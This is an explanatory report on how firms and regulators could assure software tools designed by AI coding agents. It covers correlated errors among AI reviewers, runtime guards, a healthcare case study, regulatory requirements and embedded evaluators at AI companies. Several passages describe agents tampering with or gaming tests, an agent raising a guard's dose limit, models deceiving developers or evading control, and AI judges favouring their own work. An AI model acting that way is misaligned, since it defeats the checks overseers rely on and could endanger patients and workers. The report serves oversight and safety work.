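If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 90%.

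*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this correlation among nine AI judges and found an average of 0.39. At that level, about 4.5% of faults would get past both reviewers in the example. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would probably not all have been wrong on any item. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The usual formula for this figure is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation, so adding judges at the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6.

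The comparison of more than 350 models that Tan cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

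These results come from multiple-choice questions and old models, and agreement on wrong answers is not the same measure as *ρ*. Reviewers looking for faults in dosing code might overlap more or less. Better models should also make fewer mistakes overall. If two new reviewers each missed 2% of faults with a correlation of 0.8, about 1.6% of faults would get past both, fewer than with the older pair in the example. But the second reviewer would add very little, and a firm that counted it as an independent check would be badly overconfident.

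AI reviewers can also be biased. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong. If a firm upgrades its coding agent but keeps an old AI reviewer, the reviewer might therefore reject good designs.

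AI systems also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. A reviewer from another company should help with this bias, but less with blind spots that the systems share.

An AI review is most useful when it finds a fault. If the reviewer reports that the calculator mishandles a weight of 1.4 kilograms, an engineer can check by entering that weight, without having to trust the reviewer. A review that finds no faults is much weaker evidence. To estimate how strong that evidence is, a firm could plant known faults in the code, as it could for human reviewers, and count how many each AI reviewer misses and how many all of them miss.

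### Runtime guards

The methods so far all examine a design before use. A *runtime guard* is a simpler, well-verified component that checks or limits a less trusted one while it operates. Tan cites Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who argued in 2025 that when engineers can get only weak assurance about a component, the rest of the system should compensate. It might use a strongly assured guard or a second component of a different design.

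For an infusion pump, the guard could store a maximum hourly dose per kilogram for each drug, set by the hospital's pharmacists, and block anything higher. It might need only a few dozen lines of code, which a person could read and a proof tool could verify. Even if the calculator were 5,000 lines that nobody had read, the guard would still block any dose above the limit.

The guard must not rely on the component it is guarding. Suppose the calculator wrongly converts a 20-kilogram child's weight to 44 kilograms, more than doubling the dose. If the guard uses the converted weight, the dose per kilogram will look normal and the guard will allow it. The guard needs the weight the nurse entered. The designing system also must not be able to change the guard. Otherwise, an agent told to reduce the number of refused doses might raise the dose limit.

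Guards are especially useful when AI keeps revising a tool, because the evidence for a guard still applies after each new version. If a verified scanner stops a warehouse vehicle whenever a person is in its path, the scheduler can change its routes every hour without anyone having to verify the scanner again. This is true only while the guard's assumptions hold. If the AI also raises the vehicles' speed from 1.2 to 2 metres per second, the scanner may no longer detect people early enough.

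Limits are also much better at stopping large errors than small ones. A limit set at 1.5 times the usual dose would let through an overdose of 40%. Setting it lower would catch more mistakes but would also block doses that a doctor had good reason to order, and staff who get frequent false alarms look for ways around them. A credit model is even harder to guard, because each bad loan looks much like a good one. The bank could cap the total value of loans approved in a day, which would limit the damage but wouldn't identify any mistakes.

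The guard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Stopping a warehouse vehicle is usually safe, but stopping a drug pump may not be if the drug is keeping up a patient's blood pressure. In that case, the guard might have to sound an alarm and let the pump continue at the last accepted rate. The guard also has to be connected to the system it limits, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not.

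### When the checks themselves fail

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a system that depends on many of these methods at once, a platform that supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice. Coding agents wrote it under the direction of an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Since she couldn't usefully review the code, she relied on tests, monitors, separate reviewing agents and a private copy of the platform where she could try each change.

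The checks accumulated over six months, mostly in response to failures. Ferris and Bonilla then compared them with four outside lists of security concerns, including US health-privacy rules. Nobody had consulted these lists while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), a respectable result for someone without software training. This means only that a check existed for each of those items, not that the platform was secure. The lists are also public, so the AI models may have learned them in training.

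Several checks gave false reassurance. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 80 return results and 78 of those pass, such a report would show a pass rate of 97.5%, although the operator would have evidence of success for only 78% of the checks.

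The most serious incident came from a monitor that could act as well as report. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. The monitor had the authority of a runtime guard but lacked the careful verification a guard needs. If it had been able only to alert the operator, she would probably have lost a few minutes.

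The operator learned to check that her tests could detect failures. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. After a failure, she had the agents recreate it to confirm that the new check would detect it. The same approach would have exposed the silent audit if someone had switched it off on purpose and checked for an alert. A firm can also treat a missing result as a failure, so that a check that stops running is noticed immediately.

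The reviewing agents were separate from the one that wrote the code and could not see its conversation with the operator. But they used models from the same family, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. For difficult decisions, the operator could also consult models from other companies, which answered without seeing one another's replies.

This evidence comes from one platform and one operator, who helped create both the software and the system for checking it. Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with project records where they could, but they had no similar platform for comparison. They can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults, and they did not assess whether the platform complied with the law. The failures are more informative than the 82% because each is a specific way a check can mislead, and none is unique to healthcare.

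### What is left for a person to judge

No automatic check can establish that a specification written in ordinary language is the right one, or decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for the wing spar. Tan assigns these questions to an authorised person, who may decide with advice clearly labelled as AI's, or may accept or reject an AI draft. Either way, the firm records who decided, what authority they had, what AI contributed, what evidence they consulted and their reasons.

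That is far more than an approval with no comment, but it guarantees only that the right person made the decision. People who review AI's work miss faults even when they are competent and trying hard. One easy precaution is to have them write down their own view before they see the AI's.

The operator of the healthcare platform herself approved the approach before an agent started work, decided which lessons future agents would receive, and authorised every change to the live system. The agents had no access to live data. Her oversight worked well for features she could see and try, such as a scheduling page, but she couldn't tell by looking whether a backup would restore. A firm should therefore probably reserve human judgement for results that people can observe, and put more effort into automatic checks for those they can't.

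Somebody also has to consider the evidence as a whole. Lee and colleagues identify seven families of evidence for the safety of AI systems, including tests, formal methods, expert opinion and data from actual use. Several kinds of evidence are not necessarily stronger than one, because they may depend on the same assumption. A proof, 30,000 successful tests and two AI reviews of a dose calculator could all depend on the pump's clock being right. If the clock runs 10% slow, each hourly dose takes 66 minutes to deliver, and none of that evidence would reveal the error.

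Dividing the work among different methods can also leave gaps between them. Tan warns that if reviewers look only at what the automatic checks leave out, nobody will check a part of the requirement that is missing from both the automatic checks and the reviewers' list. Suppose automatic tests cover the calculator's arithmetic and a nurse reviews its screen. The calculator could pass both checks even if a power cut during an infusion erases its record of how much drug the patient has already received, because neither check includes a power cut.

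## What could regulators require when the design process is automated?

Some firms will gather good evidence about AI-designed tools without being legally required to. For the rest, a regulator has to decide what evidence to require and from whom. It could examine the finished tool, the process that designed it, or the organisations that run and supply the AI design systems.

### Where should a regulator look?

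The simplest rule would require a firm to show that each version of its tool is safe enough, regardless of how it was designed. A wrong dose harms a patient just as much if the design process was careful. Firms could use whatever design method works best, and the regulator would need no expertise in coding agents. The rule suits the dose calculator because a computer can compare every answer with the correct one.

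Testing the finished tool works much less well for the warehouse scheduler. Tests can only sample what the scheduler might do, and a regulator that sees only the final results can't tell whether the agent passed on its first attempt or its two-hundredth. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, raises a related objection about the models themselves. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside an AI company long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. This partly applies to automated design, because an agent's mistakes while it works, such as deleting live stock records, may leave no trace in the scheduler.

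A regulator could instead approve the design process. It would examine how a firm sets requirements, runs its agent, tests the results and releases them, then let the firm release new versions without seeking approval each time. The FDA already does this for a narrow set of changes through its change control plans. For a tool that changes several times a week, this may be the only practical way to get any outside scrutiny before release. However, a good process can still produce a bad tool. The approval also becomes doubtful when part of the process changes, and the part most likely to change is the AI model, which the firm usually doesn't own.

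In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, to see whether it could assess a software developer's general practices and then review its products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

The case for supervising organisations is stronger when they supply the AI that designs the tools. A few AI companies supply coding agents to thousands of firms, so one flaw could reach pumps, credit models and warehouses at once. None of those customers can examine the model's training. But the supplier often doesn't know whether its agent is writing code for a pump or a game, and supervising the supplier would not reveal that workers in a particular warehouse stand on pallets.

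These approaches catch different faults, so a regulator would probably want some of each. For the dose calculator, most of the effort should go into checking the finished tool, while a scheduler that AI keeps revising needs more attention to its design process. Supervising suppliers could help with both kinds of checks but can't replace either.

### Seven candidate requirements

A regulator could build the requirements below from existing rules or ones that officials have discussed. Nobody appears to have proposed these requirements as a set.

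| Requirement | Rule it extends | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A named person who answers for the design process** | Britain's regime for senior managers in finance | Several people approve parts of a design and nobody can explain the whole | Senior staff time, and higher pay for the personal risk | Inferred, though the OCC's framework suggests an accountable executive for each use of AI |
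| **Approved bounds on what the agent may redesign** | FDA's change control plans | The agent changes something that nobody has assessed | Good ideas outside the bounds have to wait | Published for AI medical devices, inferred for other tools |
| **A fixed version and full record of the designing system** | UN and EU rules on recording software versions | Nobody can reconstruct how a faulty design came about | Storage, and months spent on an older model | Inferred |
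| **Acceptance tests that an independent party sets and holds** | Effective challenge in banking | The agent edits the tests or tailors its design to them | Fees, and delays when the tests need to change | Raised by FDA for generative AI devices, inferred for other tools |
| **No automatic release above a stated risk** | The EU rule that a designated person authorises trading algorithms | A dangerous change goes live overnight | Reviewers' time and slower releases | Inferred |
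| **Monitoring, rollback and incident reports** | Reporting duties in the UN rules on automated driving | A fault does harm for weeks before anyone connects the cases | Staff to read the alerts, and rehearsals | Monitoring and reports published for vehicles and devices, rollback inferred |
| **Duties on the model's supplier** | Article 25 of the EU's AI Act | The supplier changes the model, or learns of a fault, and the customer doesn't know | Higher prices, and some suppliers may refuse the work | Published for suppliers of AI inside a product, inferred for coding agents |

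The named person would be accountable for how the firm runs automated design, but not for every line of code. They should be able to explain what the firm asked the agent to do, what the agent is allowed to change, and why the evidence is good enough to release the result. They would also need the power to switch the agent off, since without it their only role would be to take the blame.

*Bounds* work best if they describe what the tool does, because a small change in code can have a large effect. For example, a bank might let an agent recalculate the weights in its credit model every month but not add a new input. Software that the agent cannot edit should enforce the bounds. The firm should also measure each change from the last version a person approved. If an agent may raise the traffic in an aisle by 5% over the night before, it could raise it by 165% in twenty nights.

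A full record would include the model's version, its instructions, the files and programs it could use, every attempt, including failures, and the test results. A firm with something to hide might keep a poor record. Cockburn suggests that regulators could presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. That would deal with a weakness in the EU's product liability rules, which don't clearly penalise a manufacturer for keeping no logs. A firm would also need to protect the record, since it might contain patients' details or trade secrets.

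*Independent tests* have some official support. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the data for evaluating generative AI devices and carry out parts of the assessment. For automated design, the third party would also limit the number of attempts and replace tests that the agent had effectively learned. It would need help from people who know the workplace, because a tester who has never visited the warehouse won't think of the pallets either. If the firm chooses and pays the tester, the tester also has a conflict of interest, because it may hope for more work.

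To enforce a *limit on automatic release*, the regulator has to define the risk. The chance of a software fault is very hard to estimate, so the limit should probably depend on the worst harm a faulty change could plausibly cause. A change to the scheduler that could only waste time might go live automatically, while one that could put vehicles near people would need a person's approval. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering a similar range of requirements for changes to generative AI devices, from a note in the manufacturer's own records to prior FDA authorisation.

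*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It can make things worse, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed new code during the crisis, so a firm should rehearse a rollback of the whole system. Rollback also can't reverse every effect of the new version. A bank can restore last month's credit model in minutes, but it still owns the bad loans made using the new one.

*Incident reports* should cover near misses and identify the AI system that designed the tool, including its version. A warehouse with two near misses has little evidence about the cause, but a regulator with reports from 40 warehouses might notice that most of them used the same AI system to design their tools.

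The *supplier's duties* could include giving notice before it changes or withdraws a model, keeping old versions available for a stated period, and telling customers about known weaknesses. The FDA's idea of a master file covers some of these duties, but it would be voluntary and apply to models inside a device. A supplier could reasonably refuse to vouch for the tools its customers' agents produce, but it could not reasonably keep quiet about a fault it has found in its own model.

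### An assurance file for the warehouse scheduler

Lee and colleagues describe a common way to organise a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* establishes relevant facts, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The sketch below applies that structure to a warehouse with 50 vehicles, where an agent revises the routing rules while the scheduler is in service. No law currently requires such a file, and its contents are illustrative, inferred from the requirements above.

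The main claim is that the scheduler will not cause a vehicle to injure anyone in this warehouse, given its present layout and a maximum vehicle speed of 1.2 metres per second. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Who signs | What withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The scheduler never sends a vehicle into an aisle where people are picking goods** | An automatic check of each version against the map and shift pattern, and two weeks of watching the floor | The warehouse's safety manager, after consulting the pickers | A vehicle in an occupied aisle, or a new layout or shift pattern |
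| **Vehicles stop for people even if the schedule is wrong** | The manufacturer's certificate, and braking tests with full loads | The vehicle manufacturer for the certificate, the safety manager for the tests | A failed test, or a change in speed, load, floor surface or scanners |
| **The agent cannot go outside its bounds** | Access settings, and a trial in which staff try to get forbidden changes through | The person named as answerable for the design process | A forbidden change that gets through, or any access by the agent to the tests |
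| **Each new version passes tests that the agent has not seen** | Results from the independent tester, including the number of attempts | The tester | A leak of the tests, or a new AI model |
| **Staff would notice a bad version and remove it quickly** | A timed rehearsal every three months, and a weekly count of emergency stops | The operations manager | A missed rehearsal, a monitor that stops reporting, or too many emergency stops |

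The argument has to show how these claims fit together. The first is that vehicles stay away from people, and the second is that people are protected if the first turns out to be false. The second is only useful if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the sensors that register pickers in an aisle and the scanners on the vehicles both look for legs near the floor. Both would miss a worker standing on a pallet, who would have no protection even though the file seemed to describe two. The easiest way to find this out is to ask the pickers, since they know where they stand while working.

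The warehouse should decide in advance how many emergency stops are too many. If its vehicles normally make about 40 emergency stops for people each week, the limit might be 60. If the stops are independent, chance alone would produce that many in a week only about once in ten years. But they may not be independent, because more people are on the floor in busy weeks, so counting stops per thousand journeys might work better.

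The warehouse could normally stay open after approval was withdrawn. Staff would restore the last approved version and suspend the agent's permission to change it until the relevant person had signed again. But if the vehicles might not stop for people, the warehouse would have to halt them.

On an ordinary night, the agent might propose new routes to relieve congestion. The automatic check finds that they would raise traffic in aisle 7 by 12% over the approved version, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the safety manager has to review them. The manager sees a list of the aisles and times that would change, without having to read any code. Feng and colleagues call this kind of comparison "specification-level diffing" and list it as a subject for research, so a warehouse may not yet be able to buy a good tool for it.

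In the EU, the authority that enforces workplace safety law is the natural one to request such a file, because employers already have to assess risks to their workers. It probably couldn't approve every file in advance, but it could more easily require the warehouse to keep the file and produce it at an inspection. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry where oversight bodies could compare verified safety cases and trace changes between versions, which would help an authority spot an assumption that many warehouses share.

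### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The warehouse's file depends on an AI model that the warehouse can't inspect, though someone else might be able to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic has since compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

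*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

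METR's first large assessment shows how much redactions can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, a much wider right than the October announcement describes, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

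The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A supplier that could block unfavourable findings might well have blocked the second finding.

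OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each have a narrower task in it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating in its models. Transluce takes no payment, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

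OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The restriction on internal models may not matter much to a warehouse that uses a released model, but it matters more to the public because a company's strongest systems for designing tools may be unreleased.

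Six evaluators from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo on one such limit: it can't publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the programme falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

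All these arrangements give evaluators less power than US bank examiners have. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to change, while the evaluators have only the access that companies allow. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing them. But METR and Apollo can tell the public at least some of what they learn, whereas US law keeps most bank examination findings confidential.

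Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI suppliers.

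The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This answers Gyges's point about authority, because a company could not dismiss them. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December. Congress would still have to balance publication against secrecy. If government evaluators worked under the same confidentiality rules as bank examiners, the public and the firms that buy AI systems to design tools might learn less from them than from METR.

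Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The power to block a model would not cover a coding agent that wrote unsafe schedulers for a thousand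 warehouses.

The embedded evaluators mostly study whether models deceive their developers or escape control, and they aren't looking for that kind of fault either. Some of their work is still useful to the warehouse, because an agent that hides its actions or tampers with tests would undermine every claim in the file. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims.

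A supplier could, for example, claim that its agent edits tests it has been told to leave alone in fewer than one task in 1,000. An evaluator with access to the model could check this with about 3,000 suitable tasks, provided it found no failures, and a warehouse could cite the result. This application is an inference, but a checked claim like this would be much more useful to a customer than a general assurance that the model is safe.

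### Would the rules slow useful repairs?

Reviews would sometimes delay repairs, and the delay can do more harm than the review prevents. Suppose a bug in the scheduler costs a warehouse $2,000 a day in late deliveries, and reviewing the agent's repair would take two days, for a total of $4,000. If the repair has a 1% chance of creating a hazard that would cause $1 million of harm, and the review catches half of such hazards, the review prevents $5,000 of expected harm and is narrowly worth doing. If the repair stays within tight bounds and the chance is only 0.1%, the review prevents only $500 of expected harm, and the warehouse should release the repair at once.

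The main reason to combine bounds with a limit on automatic release is to reduce the amount of review. An agent that makes 100 changes a month might create 200 hours of review, but only 20 if 90 of the changes stay within the bounds and need no review.

Dangerous faults need a different rule, because people may be hurt while they wait for the repair. A firm should always be free to stop a tool or restore an approved version without asking anyone. The agent's permission to make emergency changes should probably cover little more than stopping the vehicles or slowing them all down. Even a change that appears to add caution, such as closing an aisle, could be dangerous if it sends all the vehicles down the next one.

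### Would they favour large firms?

Much of the cost is the same for a firm of any size. If independent tests cost $60,000 a year, a company with 300 similar warehouses pays $200 per warehouse, while a company with one warehouse pays the whole amount. Large firms can also afford specialist staff and may be able to negotiate with an AI supplier over terms that a small firm would have to accept.

Exempting small firms would be a poor solution, since their vehicles are just as heavy. US bank guidance mostly leaves out smaller banks, but a bank's size is some guide to how much damage its models can do, while a tiny firm can still run dangerous warehouse machinery. Scaling the duties to the risk and sharing the fixed costs would be better. A trade association could pay for a common set of hidden tests, and each warehouse would add only the tests that depend on its own layout.

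Models that anyone can download would also help, because a firm with its own copy can keep a fixed version indefinitely. Feng and colleagues recommend research on open and auditable models to reduce dependence on a few companies. But if such a model has a fault, nobody may be available to help, and a small firm is unlikely to find the fault itself.

### Would they produce signatures without understanding?

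This is the most serious of the three objections, because the assurance file needs several signatures but an AI system could write all the text that people sign. Cockburn complains that most AI governance "substitutes documentation for justification". In British healthcare, formal duties don't even guarantee the documentation. National Health Service (NHS) standards divide accountability for digital tools between their makers and users, but research that Cockburn cites found that only 25.6% of the digital technologies in use at NHS organisations were fully assured.

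Asking people to sign for one claim each should help a little, because an operations manager who may know nothing about routing algorithms can still tell whether last month's rehearsal worked. The person who answers for the whole design process has a harder job, and an inspector who asks that person for an explanation may hear a fluent one that an AI agent prepared.

An inspector could instead choose, say, ten situations, such as a blocked aisle, a failed sensor or a vehicle that breaks down with a full load, and ask the person to predict in writing how the scheduler would respond. Running the same situations in a simulator would show which predictions were right. Nobody could predict the exact route of every vehicle, so the questions should concern what matters for safety, such as whether vehicles would enter an aisle where people are working. The test would take both sides perhaps half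 a day. No regulator has proposed it. If the person got most of the answers wrong, the inspector could suspend the agent's permission to revise the scheduler until the firm found someone who could predict its behavior better.
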